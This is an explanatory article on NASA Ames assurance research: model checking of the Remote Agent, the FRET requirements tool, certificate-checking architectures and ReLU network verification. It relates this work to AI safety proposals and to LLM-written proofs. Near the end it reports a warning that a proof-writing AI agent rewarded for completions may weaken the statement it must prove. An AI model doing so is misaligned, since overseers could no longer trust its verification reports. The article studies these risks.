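# NASA Ames assurance research and its relation to AI safety

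## Why did NASA Ames need new ways to trust autonomous software?

The Intelligent Systems Division (the Ames division) is a computer science organisation at NASA's Ames Research Center in Moffett Field, California. Its researchers build autonomous software for spacecraft, aircraft and robots. Since the late 1990s, some have also worked on assurance, which means producing justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep increasingly capable AI systems from doing harm, later took up several of the same problems, including writing precise requirements and checking neural networks.

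Most of the assurance work happens in the division's Robust Software Engineering group, formerly the Automated Software Engineering group. The division was previously called the Computational Sciences Division. NASA counts more than 400 civil servants, contractors and student interns in the division, although its *Intelligent Systems Division* page says "300+". Contractors do much of the research. Five of the seven people who wrote the main paper on the spacecraft software described below worked for outside firms or institutes. When NASA (2009) held a symposium on formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking software), all three chairs worked at Ames through a contractor or Carnegie Mellon University. Other NASA centres, notably Langley Research Center in Virginia and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, have their own specialists, and what is called "NASA's work" in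 this field is often theirs rather than Ames's.

Engineers divide the checking of software into verification, which shows that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation, which shows that those requirements are right for the real task. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows the difference. According to Lowry (2002), in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, the lander most probably shut off its engines about 30 metres up. The software cut the engines when a touchdown signal appeared, as required, so it would have passed verification against that rule alone. But the designers had not realised that the legs, unfolding at an altitude of 1.5 kilometres, could jolt the sensors and set the signal early.

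### Why test scenarios run out

Traditional spacecraft follow timed sequences of commands sent from Earth, such as firing a thruster at a time specified to a fraction of a second and stopping it 2.3 seconds later. If conditions differ from the prediction, the spacecraft stops almost all activity and waits for new commands. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* (Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) contrasted this with goal-based control, where operators state what they want (keep the camera on this target while it takes pictures) and the software works out the actions. Goal-based control is attractive for Mars missions because a signal can take 20 minutes to get there.

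Autonomous software is hard to test. Scenario testing feeds a program a prepared sequence of inputs and compares each output with the expected one. This suits scripted software, since each script is already a scenario. Pecheur (2000), in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, explained why it breaks down for software that makes its own plans. Such software senses, decides and acts on board, so testers have few ways to steer it into a chosen situation. It must also respond to any combination of events, whereas a scripted spacecraft could leave unusual ones to experts on the ground. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the system. Finally, several parts of the program run at once, and the order in which their steps interleave can change between runs, so a program can pass a test and later fail it with the same inputs. Two tasks of only ten steps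 each can interleave in 184,756 different orders.

Running a duplicate of the software as a backup does not help much either. Hardware wears out at random, so a duplicate usually survives, but a software fault is a design error that the duplicate shares. When the first Ariane 5 rocket failed, the same arithmetic overflow occurred in both the active and the backup system. Lowry expected mission-critical errors to increase faster than program size. His model makes the number of errors proportional to (S/M)^N, where S is the number of lines of code, M is the lines per module (100) and N is 1.2, so ten times the code produces about sixteen times the errors. The exponent comes from data on software cost and schedule because reliability data were hard to find, and it is better read as an informed guess than as a measurement.

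As an alternative, Ames pursued model checking, which automatically searches all reachable states of a system model for a violation of a property. The model defines what a state is, which states the system can start in, and which moves it can make from each. The checker begins at the starting states, applies every allowed move, and records the states it has visited, continuing until it finds a violation or no new states remain. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there. Because the checker controls how tasks interleave, it can try orders that a test bench might never produce.

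Model checking requires somebody to supply a model small enough to search. Pecheur noted that a property proved for four components may fail for five, and that a simplified model can leave out the detail that matters. For this reason, some practitioners call model checking a way of proving systems wrong. Some very large models can still be checked, though. Engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used an Ames translator to check a model of a plant for making rocket fuel on Mars. The model had about 10^50 states, yet the check took under a minute, because the tool represented sets of states as logical formulas and every state could be reached from the start in at most three steps.

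### The Remote Agent

The Remote Agent made this argument concrete. It was a controller that Ames and JPL built for Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies. In May 1999 the Remote Agent became the first AI software to control an operational spacecraft. It consisted of general search and reasoning procedures that worked on handwritten models of the spacecraft, and it contained no neural networks.

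Remote Agent had three main parts. The planner took a goal, such as spending an hour a day finding the probe's position, and worked out that this required turning the probe to point a camera at certain asteroids and taking pictures of them. The executive broke the plan into commands, ran many tasks at once and checked that each necessary condition, such as the camera being on, continued to hold. Livingstone diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with its model's predictions. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* compares one simulated failure to an engine warning light in a car. Livingstone correctly worked out that the sensor had failed, not the device.

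The developers tested Remote Agent extensively. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) counts 580 problem reports over two years. But the best test facilities were scarce and ran in real time. On one of them, the team fit only ten tests into four weeks, according to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999). The planner's test suite covered every pair of parameter values but missed a failure that depended on three at once: the start-up time of the ion engine, the wait until the next navigation window and the length of a turn. Late in the project, the team also tested whether the planner could always replan after a fault. Replanning could start at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day experiment, and the team picked 88 cases around the times when the shape of the plan would change. They found two more bugs and calculated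 that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of start times.

Meanwhile, in April and May 1997, an Ames team had tried model checking on part of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, 2000) describes how the team reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP to a 500-line model for SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs. The modelling took twelve person-weeks and the checking about one week, and no run took more than 20 seconds. The team checked whether the model met two requirements. A task must release its locks (its claims on parts of the spacecraft) before it ends, and it must be stopped if a condition it depends on no longer holds. SPIN found five errors. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and one only made some code run twice. The developers said that testing would probably not have found the serious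 ones.

The Remote Agent took control on 17 May 1999. At about seven the next morning the ground team saw that it had not shut down the ion engine as planned. The executive had stopped, though the spacecraft was healthy. Two of its tasks, here A and B, were in a deadlock, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send:

1. Task A compared an event counter with the value it had last recorded. The two matched, meaning no new event, so its next step was to wait for one.
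2. Before A began to wait, B signalled the event. The counter went up, but no task was yet waiting for the signal.
3. A then went to sleep, acting on a comparison that was already out of date.
4. B needed a signal from A to continue, and A would send it only after waking up.

The comparison and the wait should have been inside a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler cannot interrupt. Leaving it out had not caused a single failure in thousands of runs on the ground.

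One of the five errors from 1997 had exactly this form, but it was in different code, a background task that watched for broken conditions, where it would have caused a missed alarm instead of a deadlock. The faulty flight code was written after the 1997 study ended, so model checking had not found the flight bug and NASA had not ignored it. The study was meant to try out the method and had neither the staff nor the mandate to verify the whole executive.

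The Ames group gave itself a weekend to test whether the method could have found the flight error in time. Knowing only that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, some members read the source code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled these in Java and ran them through Java PathFinder, a translator the group had built after 1997 so that SPIN could check Java programs. It reported the deadlock. Freed and colleagues later wrote that more automated tools would very likely have caught the error before flight. That may be right, but the weekend is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search a great deal, and they still had to rewrite the LISP by hand before the checker could confirm their suspicion.

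The experiment's own team had found the cause and written a patch by Tuesday afternoon. Project managers decided not to send the patch because it had undergone little testing and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur. But they approved a new six-hour run for that Friday, which completed the remaining objectives.

### What would persuade a mission manager

The demonstration worked, but it did not lead to many more flights. Six years later, Freed and colleagues at Ames, JPL and Johnson Space Center reported that mission managers mostly still regarded intelligent control as an unacceptable risk. Even the Remote Agent, originally meant to run the spacecraft for the whole mission, had received only partial control during a non-critical period.

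They thought the managers had good reasons. The software made decisions too complex for ordinary programs, so its behaviour was hard to inspect. Much of it came from research groups, which needed to publish something new, and that need did not produce flight-quality code. The rest was custom-built, so the mission was its first real use. Failure was also expensive. Brat and Jonsson (2005), in *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration*, pointed to the two Mars missions of 1998, which cost over $300 million and were both lost although their systems were fairly simple. Managers therefore preferred to fly what had already flown, and new software could not meet that requirement on its own.

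Freed and colleagues proposed three ways to earn trust, one of which was better verification. In a controlled experiment on software for the experimental rover K9, model checking and two other analysis methods beat traditional testing, especially at finding timing errors between tasks.

Another was variable autonomy, which lets operators change how much the software decides. A manager might first let it adjust the timing of commands, then their order, then the choice between methods, and only later the choice of goals, so each step requires only a small increase in trust. Handovers also create risks. If a person takes over a task and forgets to turn a valve, the software's model of the world will be wrong.

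They rated long use as the strongest source of trust. Their example was a water-recovery system at Johnson Space Center with about 200 sensors and actuators. Its control software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, and after three months the engineers stopped staffing it overnight. Along the way, network faults repeatedly crashed the controller while the pumps stayed at their last settings, and one such crash ruined a set of filter membranes. The team then added timers that put the equipment into a safe state when communication stopped. The system was in a ground laboratory, where a ruined membrane meant a repair rather than a lost mission, and the account comes partly from people who built the software.

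Lowry argued that software with a good track record in one setting may fail in a slightly different one, and that the idea of a safe operating envelope, which works for mechanical parts, does not work for programs. The code that destroyed Ariane 5 had worked without error on Ariane 4. Long use does remove bugs and teach operators what to expect, but if Lowry is right, it is weak evidence of how the software will behave in conditions it has not yet met. This is a serious limitation for autonomous software, whose purpose is to cope with such conditions.

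In the meantime, managers could rely on control from outside the software. A single command, from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection, could disable the Remote Agent completely. Nayak and colleagues considered this important in convincing the project that it could easily take back control of its spacecraft.

The AI company Anthropic has given a similar reason for keeping humans in charge of a very different kind of system. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, its general-purpose AI model, describing the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document in training. When priorities conflict, Claude should generally put being "broadly safe" first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic ranks this even above ethics because current models can do harm through mistaken beliefs,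 flawed values or a limited grasp of context. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) traces most foreseeable cases of unsafe models to similar failings.

Anthropic's announcement does not mention NASA or aerospace, so this parallel is not a sign of influence. In both cases the developers withhold authority because they cannot yet show that the system deserves it, and they accept that experience might change the arrangement. The protections differ, though. The Remote Agent's off switch was separate software that worked regardless of what the planner computed. Anthropic uses the constitution to try to make the model itself inclined to accept correction, and acknowledges that training may not achieve this. Flawed values also have no real counterpart on Deep Space 1, where engineers worried about a wrong model or a coding error.

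### The group's work today

The Robust Software Engineering group has since moved from hand-written planners towards systems that contain machine learning, mostly in aviation. Brat (2025), in *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, summed up a NASA project on assuring complex autonomous systems. The group had created or updated more than ten tools, covering every stage of development from hazard analysis to operation. Its industrial partners included Boeing, General Electric, and the companies Wisk and Reliable Robotics. It also worked with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, on draft guidelines, and took part in an industry standards committee, SAE G-34. The slides list outside organisations for each tool, among them these:

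| Tool | What it does | Some organisations listed by Brat |
|---|---|---|
| FRET | Turns requirements in restricted English into formal logic | Lockheed, General Electric, FAA |
| AdaStress | Searches simulations for the likeliest path to a failure | General Electric, General Atomics, FAA |
| SafeDNN | Analyses neural networks | Boeing, VMware, FAA |
| AdvoCATE | Helps engineers write safety cases | Boeing, FAA, DARPA |
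| R2U2 | Monitors a vehicle while it runs | Boeing, German Aerospace Center |

These are the group's own closing slides, and they don't include how many faults the tools caught or whether a regulator approved anything because of them. The clearest case of adoption is AdaStress, which General Electric built into its suite of testing tools. On NASA's *Robust Software Engineering* page, as of August 2026, the group calls autonomy and AI a "new, and very important target" for its assurance work and still lists Java PathFinder among its tools.

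## Can safe behaviour be specified precisely enough to prove?

The Ames team that model-checked the Remote Agent had requirements it could state exactly, such as that a task must release its locks before it ends. Most requirements start out as English sentences, which are too ambiguous for a computer to check. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), an overview of four projects, ranks knowing which properties to specify among the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods. To help with this, the Ames division built the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), an open-source program that turns restricted English into formal specifications, which are requirements in mathematical or logical form that a computer can check a system against.

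### From English to temporal logic

FRET's restricted English is called FRETISH. According to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a FRETISH sentence has seven fields, in this order: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. The scope restricts a requirement to certain modes of operation.

Suppose an engineer wants this rule for software that steers an aircraft on the ground: "when the aircraft is more than 8 metres off the centreline, the controller shall stop it within 2 seconds". It fits the fields easily, but the English leaves open when the two seconds begin. Let d be the distance from the centreline in metres, let G mean "at every moment", and let F[0,2] mean "at some moment in the next 2 seconds". Two readings are:

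1. The clock starts once, when the aircraft crosses the 8-metre line: G((d > 8 now and d ≤ 8 just before) → F[0,2] stopped).
2. The clock starts again at every moment the aircraft spends beyond the line: G(d > 8 → F[0,2] stopped).

Suppose the aircraft drifts 9 metres off, stops after 1.5 seconds, and then taxis slowly back for ten seconds. This satisfies the first formula but violates the second, because early in the return trip there is no stop within the next two seconds. An engineer who wants the aircraft to recover by itself therefore needs the first reading. Neither reading is strict enough if the aircraft must stay put until somebody has inspected it, since even the second would let it creep back in bursts of under two seconds.

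FRET writes its formulas in metric temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order and timing of events. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes FRET's built-in simulator and its explanations in words and diagrams, which help engineers see what a formula implies before they adopt it. FRET produces a future-time and a past-time version of each formula. The past-time version refers only to what has already happened, so it suits a runtime monitor, which is software that watches a running system and reacts to violations. FRET can also check realisability, which means whether any controller could meet all the requirements together. If another rule forbade the aircraft to stop on a runway crossing, this check could reveal the conflict before anyone wrote the controller.

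Some ambiguity remains after the translation. In both formulas "stopped" is a variable, and an engineer still has to decide whether it means zero speed or brakes applied. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), which used FRET on an aircraft engine controller, found that FRETISH needed a way to say "for all" and "there exists". The project's industrial partner liked FRET because "it forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the English. This is one partner's opinion, not a count of errors avoided, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes before any proof.

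FRET also lets engineers file detailed requirements under a broader one, but *Plenty to FRET About*, a paper on a robot that helps people get dressed, notes that this link is purely organisational. A team could file ten checkable rules under "the robot shall not hurt the person" and prove all ten without proving the broader one.

### Trusting the checker instead of the generator

Once a requirement is exact, somebody has to prove that the program meets it. In 2006 Ewen Denney, Johann Schumann and colleagues described a method for aerospace software that another program had generated from a high-level specification. They wanted a certificate, meaning evidence that an outsider could check independently. Suppose the generated code divides a total by a count, and the safety policy (the rules that define safe code) forbids division by zero. The method has four steps:

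1. The code generator writes the program along with annotations, which are statements about what holds at particular points. Beside the division it might write "count is at least 1". Nobody has verified the generator, so this may be false.
2. A verification condition generator reads the annotated program and works out the safety obligations, formulas that have a proof only if the code is safe. One obligation here is that the count really is at least 1 whenever the program reaches the division.
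3. An automated theorem prover, also unverified, searches for a proof of each obligation.
4. A proof checker goes through each proof step by step. If every step is valid, the proofs serve as the certificate.

If the annotation is false, the obligation has no proof and the team gets no certificate. If a bug makes the prover produce an invalid proof, the checker rejects it. Either fault wastes time, but neither can lead to a certificate for unsafe code unless one of the parts the method trusts is also wrong: the verification condition generator, the proof checker, the safety policy or the domain theory (the background facts that proofs may use).

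In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published Luke Muehlhauser's interview *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems*, which opens by quoting the 2006 paper. Schumann belonged to the Robust Software Engineering group through a contractor. Muehlhauser asked him why so much of the system was untrusted. Schumann answered that code generators and theorem provers were tens of thousands of lines long, too long to verify with the technology of the time. The solution is a trusted checker, a small verified program that checks the output of a large unverified one.

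Schumann compared this to factoring. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, and verifying a program that can factor any large number is hard, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051. The checker has to run on every answer, but this doesn't matter because it is fast.

The interview shows direct contact between Ames and AI safety, since MIRI approached a member of the group about a specific paper, but it does not show that MIRI changed its research as a result. Much of what Schumann told Muehlhauser was discouraging. He said the practical bottleneck was having to trust the safety policy and the domain theory. In his experience, a formula longer than five lines very likely contains a bug, and he assumed that software of any reasonable complexity has at least as many bugs in its specification as in its code. He knew of no experiment measuring how much safer formal methods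 make a system, and he recommended using them together with testing and runtime monitoring.

Muehlhauser also asked about properties such as avoiding collisions, or obeying something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws that forbid robots to harm people. Schumann thought formal methods were strong enough for complex machines, such as the automated trains on Line 14 of the Paris Metro, but that systems involving people were harder. Researchers had written formal specifications of the system that warns pilots of an imminent mid-air collision, but in the Überlingen accident the pilots received conflicting messages from that system and from understaffed air traffic control. He called predicting human behaviour in such systems "still a big unsolved issue", and thought that many problems had to be dealt with before anyone could discuss laws of robotics.

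### What the theorem assumes

Schumann's worries also appear in an early agenda for AI safety, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). The agenda drew on a 2015 conference and was the basis for an open letter that collected over 8,000 signatures. It gives the general form of a verification theorem for an AI agent: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

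An agent with such a proof can still do harm in two ways. First, φ may be false. A valid proof that the taxiing aircraft stops within two seconds might assume dry tarmac, and on ice the aircraft would slide on. Second, ψ may be the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues used an example from the AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again and again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. More proof does not help here, because "beneficial" has no formal definition to check ψ against. Russell and colleagues noted, as Schumann did, that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code.

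"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" describes two of its research areas with the questions "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?". These match the distinction Ames uses between verification and validation, but that distinction is standard in engineering, so the match does not show that the questions came from Ames.

They also explained why AI makes φ harder to state. Engineers can define the correctness of ordinary software relative to a known machine, but designers only partly know the environment in which a robot will work. One option is to prove only that the robot acts correctly given what it knows. Learning adds another difficulty, because available statistical guarantees mostly cover unrealistically simple settings and even there need prohibitively large samples. An AI that rewrites itself would raise a problem that the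 spacecraft software did not. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, establish that another system like itself is accurate, so an AI could not simply prove that its successor's reasoning was sound.

### Putting the world into the proof

Russell and Max Tegmark later joined fifteen others in a more ambitious plan. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in very capable AI. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They proposed that developers should instead provide a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

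- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the model.

As in the Ames design, the AI can remain untrusted. If the verifier can establish the result, it does not matter how developers built the AI or whether anybody understands its inner workings. The main addition is the world model. Denney and his co-authors had to trust a domain theory about programs and their uses, while here φ has to cover every effect that bears on safety, including effects on people. None of the seventeen authors lists a NASA affiliation, although one, Clark Barrett of Stanford, has worked with Ames researchers on neural networks.

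No world model will be perfect, but Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the probability that an AI stays safe despite the model's errors. Suppose somebody has proved that, according to the model, the AI stays within the specification for n steps. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, whatever happened at earlier steps, then the model holds throughout, and the AI stays safe, with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

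With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this gives 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The true chance of safety may be much higher, since an error in the model need not lead to harm, but the proof guarantees only 37%. A 99% guarantee over the same thousand steps would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. Because the verifier cannot determine ε, people have to estimate it from evidence about the world, so the guarantee still depends on observation and judgement.

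Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex or chaotic to model adequately. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They add that an AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably to be dangerous in the most worrying ways, and that if it could do so, accurate models must be possible. Finally, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit.

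The last point is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it does not show that the resulting guarantee would be strong enough to use. The argument from dangerous plans is weaker. An AI pursuing one plan needs to predict only the parts of the world that the plan involves, while the verifier has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

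To account for human behaviour, they suggest listing a set of things people might do and requiring the specification to hold for each of them. At Überlingen, this would have meant proving safety whether the pilots obeyed the warning system or the controller. This removes the need to predict what people will do, but the requirement can be impossible to meet. A warning system cannot fly the aircraft, so safety cannot be proved if the set includes both crews making the wrong move.

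Defining harm is at least as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and their circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. They suggest using stand-ins that are easier to specify where possible, or several specifications at once. In medical research, for instance, a specification could limit how dangerous a proposed molecule may be. This works best when the AI has a narrow task. They acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as AI systems operate in more open-ended settings, as general-purpose AI normally does.

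Other AI safety researchers have mostly favoured approaches other than proof. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists which research areas were most promising, and the highest-ranked areas leaned towards practical evaluation and monitoring rather than theory. The ranking is a rough guide, because four of the top five areas had only three or four ratings each. The survey also closed in March 2025, before AI made proofs much easier to produce.

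### When proofs become cheap

Dalrymple and colleagues had expected that better automated theorem proving could make verification much easier, and by late 2026 it had. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026). The work took a few weeks. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, took experts years, but it established a much stronger result, that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires.

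EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into properties that could be proved. Fuzz tests feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes, but they check only the inputs they try. Anthropic and Theorem restated the expected outcome of each test as a property of the compiled program: for every input under 64 megabytes, it exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof-checking system, checked them. The proofs hold for single-threaded programs in a modelled version of Linux on one type of processor, and they do not rule out other kinds of bug.

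This is the 2006 architecture with a language model as the untrusted prover. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs, because it does not matter if they make things up. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same division of labour to harder properties. It proved security properties of the software behind the Signal messaging protocol, including that outsiders cannot learn the secret agreed when two users first connect. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people still have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that the proof rests on. That is only one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is still a lot to get right if,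 like Schumann, one is suspicious of formulas longer than five lines.

As proofs become easier to produce, errors in those trusted lines matter more. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They write for a company that sells verification, but their examples are valid regardless. In one, researchers gave an AI tool a deliberately false arithmetic statement to translate into logic: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45, since 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. The tool translated x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A proof checker would correctly accept such a proof, because every step is valid.

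Tolmach and Klaus also point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove instead of finding the bug. The Ames design guarded against this by having a trusted program derive the obligations from a safety policy that the prover could not change. That protection is lost if one AI writes the specification, the model of the code and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two. For Signal, a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the checker accepted proofs only against the approved version.

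The Anthropic project mostly avoided the difficulty of choosing a specification, because the fuzz tests already contained one and almost everybody agrees that a library should not crash. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that such agreement gets rarer as software gets closer to its users. A database has a fairly clear mathematical definition of correctness, while a user interface depends on guidelines, demand and taste. A specification of harmful chatbot advice is even further from anything a fuzz test could provide. The proofs of 2026 also concern ordinary programs, whose instructions people or AI systems wrote explicitly, not the neural networks that produced the proofs.

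## How can a learned component be verified, and how far does the method scale?

A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights set during training, so there are no written rules for an engineer to compare with a requirement. Ames researchers faced an especially difficult version of this problem in the early 2000s, with networks that kept learning in flight.

The networks were part of the Intelligent Flight Control System, a project at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center that used a modified F-15 fighter. Ames contributed methods for checking the networks. The aircraft's ordinary controller used the pilot's stick commands, sensor readings and a fixed model of the aircraft to work out how to move control surfaces such as the ailerons. If a surface jammed, the model no longer matched the aircraft, which then stopped responding as the pilot intended. A neural network learned from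 this mismatch and added a correction. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* lists flying such a network and testing it on simulated failures among the project's aims.

DO-178B, the standard under which the FAA certified software, required a program to behave in service as it had in testing. A neural network whose weights change in flight does not fit this rule. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, noted that such software is still deterministic, since the same inputs from the same starting point give the same result. They thought the difficulty was proving that the learning would settle on a good answer within seconds and would not make the aircraft unstable.

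Learning algorithms adjust the weights step by step to reduce an error, and they can get stuck at a setting that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. The result depends on the starting point, which testers cannot fix in advance because a pilot may switch the system on in mid-flight. Good control can also impair learning, because when the aircraft flies smoothly the commands barely change and the algorithm has little to learn from except sensor noise. Jacklin and colleagues added that some aircraft do not need learning, because engineers can calculate controller settings for each flight condition beforehand and let the computer switch between them.

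In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann proposed monitoring the network while it ran. (Schumann is the engineer MIRI later interviewed.) Their tool used the network's weights and training history to calculate an error bar around each output, a range that should contain the correct value with 95% probability. In a simulation of an undamaged F-15, the bar widened after a pilot command and narrowed again as the network adapted. When a control surface jammed, the bar became much wider, and it was widest in a case already close to the limit of stability.

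The calculation assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, which may not hold after a sudden failure. It is also unclear what the aircraft should do when the error bar is wide. The network is least reliable just after damage, when the pilot most needs its help, so disconnecting it when confidence is low could make things worse.

### Splitting a network into cases

If training stops before the network enters service, the network is a fixed mathematical function, which makes it possible to prove properties of it. Much of this work concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

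A tiny example network has one input, x, between 0 and 2, and the output y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1). Suppose safety requires y never to exceed 1.5. A quick method is to bound each unit separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2 − 2·0 = 2. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement because it combines the largest value of the first unit, which needs x = 2, with the smallest value of the second, which needs x to be 1 or less.

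Exact verification splits the problem at x = 1, where the second unit switches on:

- For x from 0 to 1, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- For x from 1 to 2, the second unit outputs x − 1, so y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which is also at most 1.

Together, the two cases prove that y ≤ 1 for every input in the range. No amount of testing could prove this, because the range contains infinitely many inputs.

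Computers can solve each case quickly because the network is linear within it, but there can be too many cases to check. Each ReLU can be on or off, so n ReLUs can produce up to 2^n cases. With 300 ReLUs, that is up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Often most of these cases never arise. In the example, the first unit is always on, so only two cases had to be checked instead of four.

### Collision avoidance

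In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) at Stanford built a tool that takes advantage of this and tested it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding. ACAS Xu was designed around a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might not fit on certified aircraft computers. The networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which are the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder) and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the one with the lowest score is chosen.

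Reluplex searches for an input that violates a property:

1. It writes the network as linear equations, with one variable for the number entering each ReLU and another for the number leaving it.
2. It looks for values that satisfy the equations and violate the property, ignoring at first whether the two numbers at each ReLU match.
3. Where they do not match, it changes one of them and then repairs any equations this has upset.
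4. If it has to fix the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case.
5. Throughout, it narrows the possible range of each variable, which often settles whether a ReLU is on or off without a split.

If the search succeeds, the result is a counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property holds. After splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tool had often settled all the rest. These are some of the results:

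| Property | Networks | Result | Time for completed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
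| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable because the property was wrong, not the networks. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so a turn can remain preferred even when the intruder is far away. The last counterexample was a real disagreement with the lookup table, and the researchers expected retraining to remove it.

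Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this leaves its answers without a strict guarantee. One remedy they suggested was to have the tool produce proofs that a separate program could check, much like the Ames design of 2006. The proved properties also cover only the advice given to aircraft. Showing that aircraft following the advice stay apart would require a model of how they move.

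The properties for ACAS Xu came from people who knew what the system should do. In *DeepSafe* (2017), Divya Gopinath and Corina Păsăreanu, of Ames and Carnegie Mellon University, worked with Guy Katz and Clark Barrett of Stanford to try to get properties from data instead. This collaboration connects Ames to "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", which Barrett later co-authored.

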